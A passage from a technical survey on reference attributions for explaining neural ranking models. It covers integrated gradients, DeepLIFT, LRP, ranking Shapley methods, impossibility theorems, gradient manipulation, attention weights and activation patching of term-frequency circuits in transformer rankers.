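Averaging the effective weights around a document still gives a slope. Integrated gradients turns these weights into contributions by averaging them along a line from a baseline to the document. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produce similar numbers by passing the score backwards through the network's layers. All three methods work on deep rankers and need little computation, which makes them convenient candidates for a reference attribution. However, they are themselves explainers, so agreement with one of them may only mean that two explainers work in similar ways.

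### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients for deep networks of any kind. In practice, one computes the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points on the line from the baseline $b$ to the document $x$, averages the results and multiplies each feature's average by the amount that the feature changed:

$$c_f\approx(x_f-b_f)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_f}\Bigl(b+\frac{k-0.5}{m}(x-b)\Bigr).$$

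As $m$ grows, the sum of the contributions approaches $F(x)-F(b)$, a property called completeness. Anyone can therefore check the arithmetic by comparing the sum with the difference between the two scores.

In the two-unit network, document A (0.8, 0.3) and document B (0.5, 0.3) differ only in $x_1$, so with B as the baseline, $x_1$ gets the whole margin of 0.7 and $x_2$ gets nothing. Ten points on the line give a sum of 0.69, which is 0.01 short, so ten points are slightly too few. Sundararajan and colleagues need between 20 and 300 gradient calculations.

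Other baselines give A very different attributions:

| Baseline | Score of the baseline | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (0.5, 0.3) | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| C (0.2, 0.6) | 0 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 1.10 |
| Zero (0, 0) | 0 | 1.67 | −0.57 | 1.10 |

Document C and the all-zero document have the same score, so completeness cannot distinguish them. But they give $x_2$ attributions of opposite sign. Raising $x_2$ lowers the score along both lines, so $x_2$ counts in A's favour when A is compared with C, which has more of it, and against A when A is compared with the all-zero document, which has none.

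### DeepLIFT and relevance propagation

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, introduced DeepLIFT, which runs the network on both the baseline and the document and records how much each unit changed. Each ReLU then gets a multiplier, the change in its output divided by the change in its weighted sum:

$$m_j=\frac{\Delta h_j}{\Delta z_j}.$$

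The multipliers replace the slopes in ordinary backpropagation. To compute a feature's attribution, one multiplies them by the weights along each route from the feature to the score, adds up the products, and multiplies the total by the change in the feature. The attributions satisfy completeness, which Shrikumar and colleagues call summation-to-delta.

With C as the baseline for A, the first unit's sum goes from −0.4 to 0.5 and its output from 0 to 0.5, so its multiplier is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The second unit's sum goes from −0.2 to 0.1 and its output from 0 to 0.1, so its multiplier is 0.1/0.3 = 0.33. For $x_1$ the total multiplier is 2 × 0.56 + 0.33 = 1.44, and its change of 0.6 gives a contribution of 0.87. For $x_2$ the total multiplier is −0.78, and its change of −0.3 gives a contribution of 0.23.

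Integrated gradients gave the same values. The two methods always agree in a network with one hidden layer, because the average slope of a ReLU along the line is exactly $\Delta h_j/\Delta z_j$, but they can differ in deeper networks.

This way of treating a ReLU is DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. Shrikumar and colleagues found it misleading for a network that computes the smaller of two features, because the rule gives all the credit to the smaller one. Their RevealCancel rule separates the inputs that raise a unit's sum from those that lower it, and averages each group's effect over the two orders of adding the groups. For A against C, it gives 0.92 and 0.18, which is closer to the Shapley values of 0.95 and 0.15. Shapley values average over orders of adding whole features.

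LRP, which Bach and colleagues proposed in 2015, starts from the score itself. It divides each unit's relevance $R_j$ among the unit's inputs in proportion to what each added to the sum $z_j$:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j}\,R_j.$$

The first unit supplies 1.0 of A's score. Its sum of 0.5 consists of 0.8 from $x_1$ and −0.3 from $x_2$, so $x_1$ receives 1.6 and $x_2$ receives −0.6. The second unit supplies 0.1, which consists of 0.8 from $x_1$, 0.3 from $x_2$ and −1 from the bias. The totals are 2.4 for $x_1$, −0.3 for $x_2$ and −1 for the bias, the same as when we multiplied A's effective weights by its feature values.

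Shrikumar and colleagues report that, in general, LRP's original rules, without adjustments for numerical stability, equal the gradient multiplied by the input, up to a scaling factor. As a reference, the basic form of LRP therefore adds nothing to effective weights, and it has the same trouble with biases. They illustrate the bias problem with the unit $\mathrm{relu}(x-10)$. Just above $x=10$ the output is almost zero, but the gradient times the input assigns about 10 to $x$ and −10 to the bias. DeepLIFT assigns almost nothing to $x$ and never assigns anything to a bias.

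### Two identical rankers with different references

DeepLIFT has a problem of its own. Suppose that features are never negative, and compare the rankers

$$\mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2-1)\quad\text{and}\quad\mathrm{relu}\bigl(\mathrm{relu}(x_1-1)-x_2\bigr).$$

The two rankers give the same score for any given document. But for the document (3, 1) and a baseline of zero, the Rescale rule gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for the first ranker and (2, −1) for the second. Integrated gradients give (1.5, −0.5) for both.

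Sundararajan and colleagues hold that attributions should be identical for networks with identical outputs, a requirement they call implementation invariance. They show that DeepLIFT and LRP violate it because the chain rule, which holds for gradients, fails for ratios of finite changes. These methods can therefore produce different references for two rankers that always give the same scores. LIME and KernelSHAP use only the scores, so they would treat the two rankers identically and could not match both references. A reference that depends on how a network is built may be reasonable for studying that network, but it does not work for scoring these explainers.

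Integrated gradients avoid the problem because they depend only on the scores and their slopes. For the same reason, a black-box method could recover them with enough queries, by changing each feature slightly in turn to estimate the gradients. Access to the weights makes the calculation faster and more accurate, but the result does not record the network's internal steps the way a decision path records a tree's.

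### Circularity and the defence from axioms

All these methods were designed to explain models, and no independent ground truth confirms their attributions on deep rankers. If a researcher uses integrated gradients as the reference and KernelSHAP scores badly, either method could be at fault, or neither. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, a model computes $\min(x_1,x_2)$. For the input (1, 3) and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give $x_1$ all the credit, (1, 0), while the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5). The researchers call it somewhat subjective to prefer either result, but with integrated gradients as the reference, KernelSHAP would score badly even if it computed the Shapley values exactly.

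The best defence of these references is that they use the network's internals, have less sampling error than black-box methods, and satisfy axioms that any good attribution should satisfy. The internals matter less than they seem to, at least for integrated gradients. The references do have less sampling error. Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for rankers with dozens of features, while integrated gradients need at most a few hundred backward passes, and checking completeness reveals much of the remaining error. But this precision doesn't help in scoring an explainer that estimates a different quantity.

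The axioms are the most serious part of the case for integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to them because no empirical test they could think of separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from artefacts of altering the data. They require implementation invariance, completeness, zero credit for features that the function does not depend on, and linearity (the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their attributions). They argue that only methods that follow a path from the baseline to the input satisfy all four, and that integrated gradients use the only path that always treats interchangeable features alike.

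Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients. They offer four repaired versions, each showing that integrated gradients is the only method in a certain class that meets a given set of conditions. One version combines linearity, completeness and zero credit for unused features with a condition called symmetric monotonicity. They also show that integrated gradients for networks with ReLU and max functions coincide with those for softplus approximations, so the sharp corners in a ReLU ranker need not be a concern.

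Even a sound proof of uniqueness would not remove the circularity. Shapley values satisfy the same four requirements and also treat interchangeable features alike, because they average over several paths where integrated gradients use one. Axioms cannot settle the choice between them, because it depends on the question being asked. Integrated gradients are a legitimate reference for an explainer that tries to estimate them, but KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, so its matching reference is a more accurate Shapley value.

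### DeepSHAP and LIME on neural retrieval models

In an early study of text rankers, *A study on the Interpretability of Neural Retrieval Models using DeepSHAP*, Fernando, Singh and Anand tested DeepSHAP, which uses DeepLIFT to estimate Shapley values. DeepLIFT's baseline for images is usually a black picture. To find an equivalent for documents, they tried five artificial or randomly chosen documents as the baseline and kept the query fixed.

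They explained three neural rankers, DRMM, MatchPyramid and PACRR-DRMM, on the top three results for 50 difficult queries from the Robust04 collection. The words that DeepSHAP picked overlapped by less than 50% between most pairs of baselines. For one document about clashes between cult members and student activists, retrieved for the query "cult lifestyles", only "cult" appeared in the top ten words for all five baselines.

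To decide which baseline was most accurate, they needed a reference and had none, so they used LIME. This table gives the share of LIME's ten most important words that were among DeepSHAP's top 50:

| Baseline document | DRMM | MatchPyramid | PACRR-DRMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens outside the vocabulary | 0.789 | 0.793 | 0.582 |
| Words common in the collection | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.633 |
| Words unlikely in the query's top 1,000 | 0.894 | 0.765 | 0.643 |
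| Random document outside the top 1,000 | 0.760 | 0.783 | 0.621 |
| Random document from the end of the top 1,000 | 0.639 | 0.759 | 0.625 |

No baseline scored highest for every ranker. For MatchPyramid, the baseline of out-of-vocabulary tokens scored highest on five of the study's six measures of recall. The researchers attributed this to MatchPyramid representing such tokens as rows of zeros, which it also uses to pad short documents. LIME deletes words, so the shortened documents contain more padding. The two explainers probably agreed because both replaced words with rows of zeros, so their agreement is little evidence that either was right.

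The researchers justified using LIME as a stand-in on the grounds that its surrogate was over 90% accurate for all three rankers. But Carmichael and Scheirer later found that a surrogate can predict well and still credit the wrong features. The low overlap between baselines is also weaker evidence of unreliability than the researchers suggest, since each baseline involves a different comparison. Comparing two random documents from the same source would have been a better test of robustness.

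### RankingSHAP and a reference made by sampling

Heuss and colleagues' explainer, RankingSHAP, estimates listwise Shapley values based on Kendall's tau. They avoided mixing two kinds of attribution by estimating the same values for their reference, which they call ground truth. For the reference, they used a separate sampling method with $2^{16}$ samples, after checking that repeated runs varied little, and a different background sample.

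The ranker was a LambdaMART-style tree model, not a neural network, but the procedure would work on either, since it needs only outputs. The researchers tested it on MQ2008, with 46 features, and MSLR-10k, with 136. These are the average distances between a feature's place in the explanation and its place in the reference:

| Explainer | MQ2008, all features | MQ2008, top 3 | MSLR-10k, all features | MSLR-10k, top 3 |
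|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.3 | 21.1 | 45.3 | 66.9 |
| KernelSHAP on scores | 8.4 | 2.7 | 33.3 | 24.1 |
| LIME on scores | 13.7 | 10.9 | 33.7 | 13.4 |
| Rank-LIME, averaged over documents | 9.1 | 1.2 | 36.8 | 13.2 |
| RankingSHAP | 3.8 | 0.1 | 26.4 | 0.7 |

The printed formula is a sum over features, but random explanations score a third of the number of features, which is what you would expect if it were an average.

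RankingSHAP was bound to do well here because it estimates the reference from a smaller sample. The smaller sample reduces accuracy very little for the most important features, but a lot for the many minor ones in MSLR-10k. LIME and KernelSHAP were explaining scores, so the results do not show that they are unfaithful. The mismatch is clearest in a second measure, the average difference in attribution values. On MSLR-10k, random attributions came about 350 times closer to the reference than KernelSHAP did, because raw scores and Kendall's tau are on different scales.

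Heuss and colleagues advise caution about these results, because the exact reference may be impossible to compute even with a lot of computing power. They added a simulated study with a ranker whose rules anyone can read. It scores job candidates by adding up skills, experience and a normalised grade. It then multiplies the total by 0.7 for candidates from one university, and by 0.1 for candidates who neither meet the job requirements nor attended a favoured university.

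They built five short lists to test whether explanations reveal these rules. On one list, the candidate with the highest total, 2.27, attended the penalised university. The penalty reduces the total to 1.59, which puts the candidate third out of four. RankingSHAP gave the university a larger attribution here than on an ordinary list, but KernelSHAP on scores and a greedy feature-selection method did not. Of the three methods, only RankingSHAP produced attributions that met the researchers' expectations on all five lists.

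However, these expectations were rough estimates from reading the rules. Five features have only 32 subsets, so pairing every subset with each of their 100 background candidates would have taken 3,200 re-rankings per list and given exact Shapley values. Even these values would have been a reference for only one chosen target, the order of the list.

### RankSHAP and its axioms

Chowdhury and colleagues took a similar approach in RankSHAP but replaced Kendall's tau with NDCG. They had called an earlier version a gold standard for ranking attributions. They adapted four axioms from game theory, and only the Shapley values of NDCG satisfy all four. The attributions must add up to the change in NDCG between the baseline order and the full order. A feature that never changes NDCG must get zero, and two features that always change it equally must get equal credit. If a feature adds at least as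 much to NDCG in one ranker as in another, whatever other features are present, its attribution in the first must be at least as large.

Chowdhury and colleagues also claim that RankingSHAP satisfies none of the axioms, whereas Heuss and colleagues say that it inherits them from SHAP. Heuss and colleagues are right about their own definition, because Shapley's result holds for any rule that assigns a number to each subset of features, and Kendall's tau with the original order does this. Chowdhury and colleagues instead analyse a surrogate model fitted by minimising the square of Kendall's tau between its order and the ranker's. As printed, that formula would favour a surrogate whose order was uncorrelated with the ranker's. They also argue that an irrelevant feature could change the number of pairs that tau compares, but these are pairs of documents, and adding a feature does not add documents.

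Another of their axioms is that a measure of ranking quality should never fall when a document becomes more relevant. NDCG violates it. A ranking of two documents with grades 1 and 0, in that order, has an NDCG of 1. If the second document's grade rises to 2, the NDCG drops to 0.86, because the ideal order has changed. This violation doesn't invalidate the attributions, since the grades stay fixed while the features change.

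The source of the grades matters more. With human judgements, RankSHAP would explain how each feature affects the quality of the results, and a feature that influenced the ranking but made it worse could get a negative attribution. Chowdhury and colleagues mostly infer the grades from the ranker's own scores, which gives the original order an NDCG of 1 by construction. Only this version suits a test of faithfulness, because its attributions describe what keeps the ranker's order in place.

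For their evaluation, they had no reference attributions. They added up the attributions of the words in each document, sorted the documents by the totals and compared the result with the ranker's order by Kendall's tau. Each explainer could use 5,000 samples and its seven most important words. These are the results for the top ten documents on MS MARCO:

| Explainer | BM25 | BERT | T5 | Llama 2 |
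|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| EXS | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Rank-LIME | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| RankingSHAP | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| RankSHAP | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

RankSHAP also led on Robust04, but those results need checking. For BERT and for T5, all six of its Robust04 figures match its MS MARCO figures to two decimal places. That is very unlikely for two different collections, and a copying error seems more plausible.

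The test also measures only how well attributions work as weights in a simple additive ranker with seven words, which is narrower than faithfulness. If BERT's score depends on combinations of words, correct Shapley values may not reproduce its ranking, and another set of weights may do better.

In a user study, thirty people used attributions to put five passages in order. Their agreement with BERT's order was 0.56 with RankSHAP, 0.52 with RankingSHAP and 0.23 with random attributions. The reported 19.1% lead over the strongest competitor is actually the lead over Rank-LIME, which scored 0.47. The lead over RankingSHAP is about 8%. The random-attribution result shows that people partly relied on their own sense of the topic, so the study is better evidence of whether explanations are useful to readers than of whether they match the ranker.

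### What complete and linear attributions cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that every complete and linear attribution method, including exact Shapley values and integrated gradients, leaves some simple questions open. Linearity here only requires that, when a model is additive, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own term were the whole model.

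Suppose two rankers each use a single feature, $x$. The first computes $0.5x$. The second rises linearly from 0 at $x=0$ to 0.8 at $x=0.7$, then falls with a slope of −1. Both score 0 at $x=0$ and 0.5 at $x=1$, so with a baseline of zero, completeness requires an attribution of 0.5 for a document at $x=1$ in both cases. But raising $x$ to 1.1 increases the first score to 0.55 and reduces the second to 0.40, so the attribution alone doesn't show which way the score will move.

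Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two behaviours someone might want to tell apart, such as rising and falling, or changing and staying constant. They treat the question as a hypothesis test that uses only the attribution. In the worst case over all the models in question, the test's true positive rate cannot exceed its false positive rate, so it need not do better than guessing. The theorem has two conditions:

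- The baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood of the document that the question is about. One sufficiently different training document is enough if the baseline is the training data.
- The class of possible models must be rich enough to include any function that behaves in the specified way near the document and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

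They also tested trained networks, since a worst case may be rare in practice. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They checked these predictions by varying one feature at a time by up to 10% in each direction. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, smoothed gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, though not reliably, and every method was close to guessing on the images.

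The theorem does not cover several cases. In a linear model, the usual methods identify the behaviour correctly. For sufficiently small changes, the gradient answers the question, which it can do because it does not satisfy completeness. The theorem's first condition fails if the baseline lies inside the neighbourhood, as can happen when one document serves as the baseline for a very similar rival. A method can still give a wrong answer outside the theorem's scope.

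Repeated queries also work. Suppose a model's output can change no faster than its input, and we want to know whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by more than 1%. A bound from Bilodeau and colleagues implies that five random queries would detect such a feature at least 92% of the time, with no false alarms. They estimate that testing ten features together would take roughly 20,000 queries.

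Without further assumptions, the theorem rules out reading a contribution as a sensitivity. It does not show that integrated gradients or Shapley values are wrong, and in the example with two rankers, 0.5 is the correct contribution in both. A study that scores explainers against integrated gradients can therefore show which one best recovers contributions along that path, but that explainer may be useless to someone who wants to know which change to a page would raise its rank. Anyone with the ranker can answer that question by changing the page and running the ranker again.

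### Manipulated gradients

Other research shows that attributions can change a great deal while predictions hardly change. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, altered image classifiers so that LRP and other explainers highlighted misleading parts of the pictures, with little loss of accuracy. Dombrowski and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made barely visible changes to the images instead of the network. The outputs stayed nearly constant, but the attributions took on patterns that the researchers had chosen. Wang and colleagues (2020) showed the same problem in text models in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*.

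One reply is that the attributions may still be faithful, because an altered network computes a different function and its gradients are the correct slopes of that function. Two functions can differ by less than 0.001 everywhere and still have very different slopes. These results are therefore evidence against using the slope at one point to summarize what a model does, but not evidence that the gradient was miscalculated.

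Dombrowski and colleagues trace the effect to the curvature of the network's output and recommend smoothing, for example by replacing ReLUs with softplus functions when computing the explanation. Smoothing makes attributions harder to manipulate, but it also changes the reference, just as softplus changed A's gradient in the two-unit network. A researcher who smooths therefore has to report how much the reference changed.

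Deliberate manipulation matters mainly when a company supplies both the ranker and the explanation, as it might in an audit. Researchers who train their own rankers for a benchmark have no reason to manipulate the gradients, but ordinary training on relevance grades does not directly control them. Training the same ranker several times from different random starts and comparing the reference attributions would show how much they vary when the rankings are about equally good.

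Completeness partly protects integrated gradients, because their sum cannot change unless the scores do, but the way that sum is divided among features still can. Shapley values are safer in one respect, because they depend on scores and not on slopes. If no score in the calculation changes by more than 0.001, no Shapley value can change by more than 0.002. However, most of those scores are for mixtures of the document and the baseline, and a manipulated ranker could score real documents normally but treat the mixtures differently.

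## Extracting references from transformer models that rank text

A transformer ranker takes raw text, so a reference attribution for it should give a number to each word of the query or the document. Some transformer rankers calculate their score as a readable sum, but its terms belong to positions in the text or entries in a vocabulary, so turning them into a reference attribution for the input words takes more work. Researchers have also looked inside these rankers for circuits, small groups of components that carry out an identifiable part of the calculation.

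### What each design's score sums over

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. Each layer then updates the vectors. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, processes each vector on its own. Rankers built on BERT also add a SEP token after each text and a CLS token at the start. The final vector of the CLS token often represents the whole input.

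Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) explain in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* that designs differ mainly in when they combine the query with the document. A cross-encoder reads both texts as one input, so it can combine them in every layer. The other designs process the two texts separately and combine them only at the end.

| Design | Score | Exact split |
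|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder | A small classifier applied to the final CLS vector | Over the inputs to the classifier's last layer |
| Dual encoder | Dot product of one query vector and one document vector | Over the entries of the vectors |
| Late interaction (ColBERT) | Sum of each query token's best match in the document | Over query tokens |
| Learned sparse (SPLADE) | Sum over vocabulary terms of query weight times document weight | Over vocabulary terms |

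Splitting the score of a cross-encoder or dual encoder by vector entry is of little use, because nobody knows what an individual entry stands for. Dual encoders that average their token vectors are an exception, because their score can also be split by document token. If three document tokens have dot products of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 with the query vector, the score is their average, 0.4, and each token contributes a third of its dot product. The score of a dual encoder that uses only the CLS vector can't be split this way.

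ColBERT keeps a vector for every token. With $u_i$ for the query tokens and $v_j$ for the document tokens, its score is

$$F(q,d)=\sum_i \max_j\, u_i\cdot v_j.$$

If a document's best matches for the three tokens of a query are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, its score is their sum, 1.8, and the three numbers show exactly how much each query token contributes. The difference between two documents' scores can be divided the same way, because both documents are scored on the same query tokens. A second document with best matches of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 scores 1.9. The token-by-token differences are 0.2, 0 and −0.3, so the first document ranks lower because of the third token.

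The split is less informative about the document. Each query token counts only its best match among the document tokens. If that match has a similarity of 0.9 and the second best has 0.8, deleting the matched document token would lower the score by 0.1, provided the other vectors stayed the same. Crediting that token with the full 0.9 measures its contribution from a similarity of zero, which deletion rarely produces.

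SPLADE turns each text into a list of weights, one for every term in BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000, and most of the weights are zero. Suppose someone searches for "nyc snowfall" and a document reads "Manhattan gets 75 cm of snow a year". The score might be

- 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8 for "snow",
- 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for "york", and
- 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2 for "winter".

The total is 2.4, and a quarter of it comes from "york" and "winter", which occur in neither text. Both terms can still be traced to token positions, because SPLADE computes a term's weight from a number at each token. The first version of SPLADE adds these numbers, and a later version keeps only the largest. "York" probably comes from the position of "Manhattan".

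### Why a position is not a word

When a ranker compares two token vectors, each already contains information from the surrounding words. For example, if a document contains "river bank", the final vector for "bank" might be half its own content and half that of "river". If the "bank" content has a similarity of 0.3 with a query token and the "river" content has a similarity of 0.9, the match is 0.15 + 0.45 = 0.6. Splitting ColBERT's score by token position attributes all 0.6 to "bank", although three quarters of it came from "river".

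Even 0.15 and 0.45 would not be final, because the half-and-half mixture itself depends on both words. Replacing "river" with "savings" would change both the neighbour's share of the mixture for "bank" and the content it adds. A real ranker repeats this mixing over several layers, with a dozen heads in each. The same mixing happens for the query and in SPLADE.

Vast and colleagues describe ColBERT and SPLADE as more explainable than cross-encoders. This is fair, since the last step of both models' calculations can be inspected. But an explainer such as LIME deletes words from the input, which also changes the vectors of the remaining words. It would look wrong when scored against a split of the relevance score over positions, even if it measured the effect of every deletion perfectly. The exact splits suit only an explainer whose features are the units being split over, such as the best matches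 themselves.

### Attention weights as a candidate

Attention weights seem to describe directly how a transformer mixes information across tokens. For each token, an attention head assigns a weight between 0 and 1 to every token it can attend to, and the weights sum to 1. The head then outputs the weighted average of those tokens' value vectors. The weights are easy to extract and need no baseline.

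In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain predictions on a range of language tasks. They found that the weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance, and that they could find very different weights that led to equivalent predictions.

A small example illustrates their second result. Suppose three words have values of 1, 2 and 3. The attention weights (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both give an output of 2, even though the second word gets all the attention in the first case and none in the second.

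Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a test must consider the whole model. Their four tests include a comparison with uniform weights and a measure of how much attention varies between training runs. Another test freezes the weights from a trained model and checks how useful they are in a simple diagnostic model. Alternative weights that leave predictions unchanged did badly on this test, which suggests that the original weights held information the alternatives lacked.

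Both studies examine recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time, so neither settles the question for transformers. The low correlation with gradients is also weak evidence, since gradients measure sensitivity and nobody had shown that they were the right standard. But Wiegreffe and Pinter defend attention as a source of information about a model, and a reference attribution has to meet a stricter requirement. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful importance scores for input words should prefer attention to methods designed to produce them. For most rankers there is no good reason to, because attention weights leave out the value vectors. SEP tokens, which separate segments of text, often receive heavy attention while contributing little, as Vast and colleagues confirm for cross-encoders. A reference made of raw weights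 could therefore rank a separator above every word.

According to Vast and colleagues, researchers now combine attention with other methods. In their own study, they first use a gradient-based method to identify which heads matter, then examine the attention patterns to see which tokens those heads connect.

Some recent rankers are an exception because they use attention as the score. *HeadRank* (2026) and *Re³Rank* (2026) describe large language models that read all the candidate documents and then the query. Each document's score comes from the attention from the query's tokens to the document's tokens. *Re³Rank* describes a version that uses only heads whose attention predicted relevance on a small annotated set. When the score is a plain sum of attention weights, it can be split exactly into contributions from pairs of query and document tokens.

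The other candidates are part of this split's baseline, because each token's weights sum to 1 and a document can lose points when another candidate attracts more attention. The tokens of later documents may also have absorbed information from earlier ones. *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking* (2026) points out that the useful heads can differ between queries. If a ranker selects its heads for each query, the reference has to use the same heads.

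### Attributions for pairs of texts

Integrated gradients give one number per input feature, but a match involves two words, one from each text. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023) extends the method to pairs, for dual encoders that use the same network $e$ on both texts. It needs a reference input $r$ that scores zero with every text. The score of texts $a$ and $b$ is then

$$e(a)\cdot e(b)=\sum_{i,j}(a-r)_i\,\bigl(J_a^{\top}J_b\bigr)_{ij}\,(b-r)_j,$$

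where $J_a$ contains the slopes of the encoder's output, averaged along the line from $r$ to $a$. Adding up the terms for each pair of tokens gives a table that sums to the score.

Suppose the encoder outputs one number instead of a vector. Two query words contribute 1.0 and 0.5 to the query's number, and two document words contribute 0.8 and −0.2 to the document's. The score is the product of the two numbers, 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Each pair of query and document words is attributed the product of their contributions, which gives 0.8 and −0.2 for the first query word and 0.4 and −0.1 for the second. Adding over the query words gives 1.2 for the first document word and −0.3 for the second.

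These totals equal the ordinary integrated gradients for the document with the query held fixed. The table also breaks them down by query word, so it can show which match produced a document word's contribution.

The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) notes that the exact version requires fine-tuning the encoder. It also reports that an approximate version works on any encoder and correlates well enough with the exact one. Because fine-tuning produces a different ranker, the exact table is a reference only for that ranker, and the explainers under test have to explain the fine-tuned model too. Someone who only needs scores for document words can avoid this by using ordinary integrated gradients, which don't require a baseline document that scores zero.

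The method also doesn't always attribute the score to the input words. In one example, the 2023 paper explains a similarity of 0.82 with an error of about 0.001, using 500 steps, but it divides the score among the token vectors at layer nine. Those vectors already include context from other tokens, as ColBERT's do. The method doesn't apply to cross-encoders, because their score isn't a product of two separate encodings.

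### How activation patching works

Gradients and attention weights come from a single run of the ranker. Activation patching changes something inside the ranker and records what happens to the score. Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024), in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, adapted it to retrieval. To find out where a ranker registers an extra occurrence of a query word, they proceeded as follows:

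1. Make two versions of a document that differ in one respect. For the query "average snowfall nyc", one version ends with an extra "snowfall" and the other, the baseline, with a filler word, "a". Both have the same length.
2. Run the ranker on both versions and store the scores and all the internal activations.
3. Run it on the baseline version again, but replace one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with the stored value from the other version.
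4. Calculate how much of the difference in score the replacement recovers:

$$\text{effect}=\frac{\text{patched score}-\text{baseline score}}{\text{perturbed score}-\text{baseline score}}.$$

If the baseline scores 10, the version with the extra word scores 12 and the patched run scores 11.5, the effect is 0.75. Repeating steps 3 and 4 for every component and position shows where the extra word matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that effects can be below 0 or above 1, because a patch can push the score the wrong way or overshoot. *MechIR* (Parry, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides software for such experiments on retrieval models.

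Patching can also run in the opposite direction, from the baseline into the perturbed version. *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a practical guide, warns that the two directions are not symmetric. Suppose either of two heads is enough to raise the score. Copying either head's output into the baseline run recovers the whole difference, so each has an effect of 1. Replacing either head's output in the perturbed run with its baseline value changes nothing, so each has an effect of 0. Patching effects therefore need not add up to any fixed total, unlike the contributions in a reference attribution.

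### Term-frequency heads in a dual encoder

Chen and colleagues applied the procedure to TAS-B, a dual encoder with 6 layers of 12 heads. They altered the top 100 documents for each of about 6,800 MS MARCO queries and kept the 100 queries whose scores changed most. Heads 0.9 (layer 0, head 9), 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8 stood out. Patching them raised the baseline document's score to at least that of the perturbed document, and disabling them significantly reduced performance. In heads 0.9 and 1.6, the added word attends mainly to its other occurrences.

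The heads had a strong effect on the 10% of documents that ranked highest for each query and almost none on the lowest 10%. Chen and colleagues infer that the heads amplify existing evidence of relevance. When they removed query words instead of adding them, they found no important heads.

Two groups in Amsterdam repeated the work. Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025), in *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*, found the same four heads when the extra word came at the end of an English document. When the word came at the beginning, the effects were close to zero, and three of the four had the lowest effects of all the heads. No head had a comparable effect for Spanish or Chinese text, or for document length.

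van Marken and Petcu (2025), in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, discovered that the original code put the filler word in a different place from the one the paper describes. With the filler in the right place, head 3.8 dropped out and three heads remained. Much of the effect also moved from earlier occurrences of the word to the added one. A misplaced "a" in the baseline had changed the answer, so patching depends on the baseline as much as contributions do.

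They also kept adding copies of the word. Another copy lowered the score in about 8% of pairs at first, and in 39% once there were ten copies. They removed these pairs and found that in the rest, the effects of two pairs of heads followed logarithmic curves, which they take as a sign that repeated words have diminishing returns. The curves fit closely, but they have two parameters and cover only five repetition counts. The formula for the effects also divides by a score difference that shrinks as copies are added, which could inflate the effects by itself.

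### A BM25-like circuit in a cross-encoder

Activation patching shows that a head affects the score, but not which later components carry the effect. Path patching isolates one route. After the two normal runs, a third run patches the sending component, freezes everything else and lets only one receiving component recalculate. A fourth run patches in the recalculated receiver and records the score. Researchers can trace a chain of heads by starting at the score and working backwards.

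Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Pathway to Relevance*, did this for a 12-layer MiniLM cross-encoder, using about 10,000 pairs of queries and documents from MS MARCO. They compared what they found with BM25, whose full formula is

$$\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\,\frac{\text{TF}(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{\text{TF}(t,d)+k_1\bigl(1-b+b\,|d|/\text{avgdl}\bigr)}.$$

TF is the term's count, IDF its rarity, and $|d|/\text{avgdl}$ the document's length relative to the average. The constants $k_1$ and $b$ control how quickly repetitions stop counting and how much long documents lose. Lu and colleagues describe a circuit with corresponding parts:

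- Thirteen matching heads in layers 0 to 8 connect identical and similar words. Their attention correlates with the similarity of the two words at 0.50 on average, against 0.13 for other heads.
- Two heads, 8.10 and 9.11, spread information about matches from rare query words to the rest of the query.
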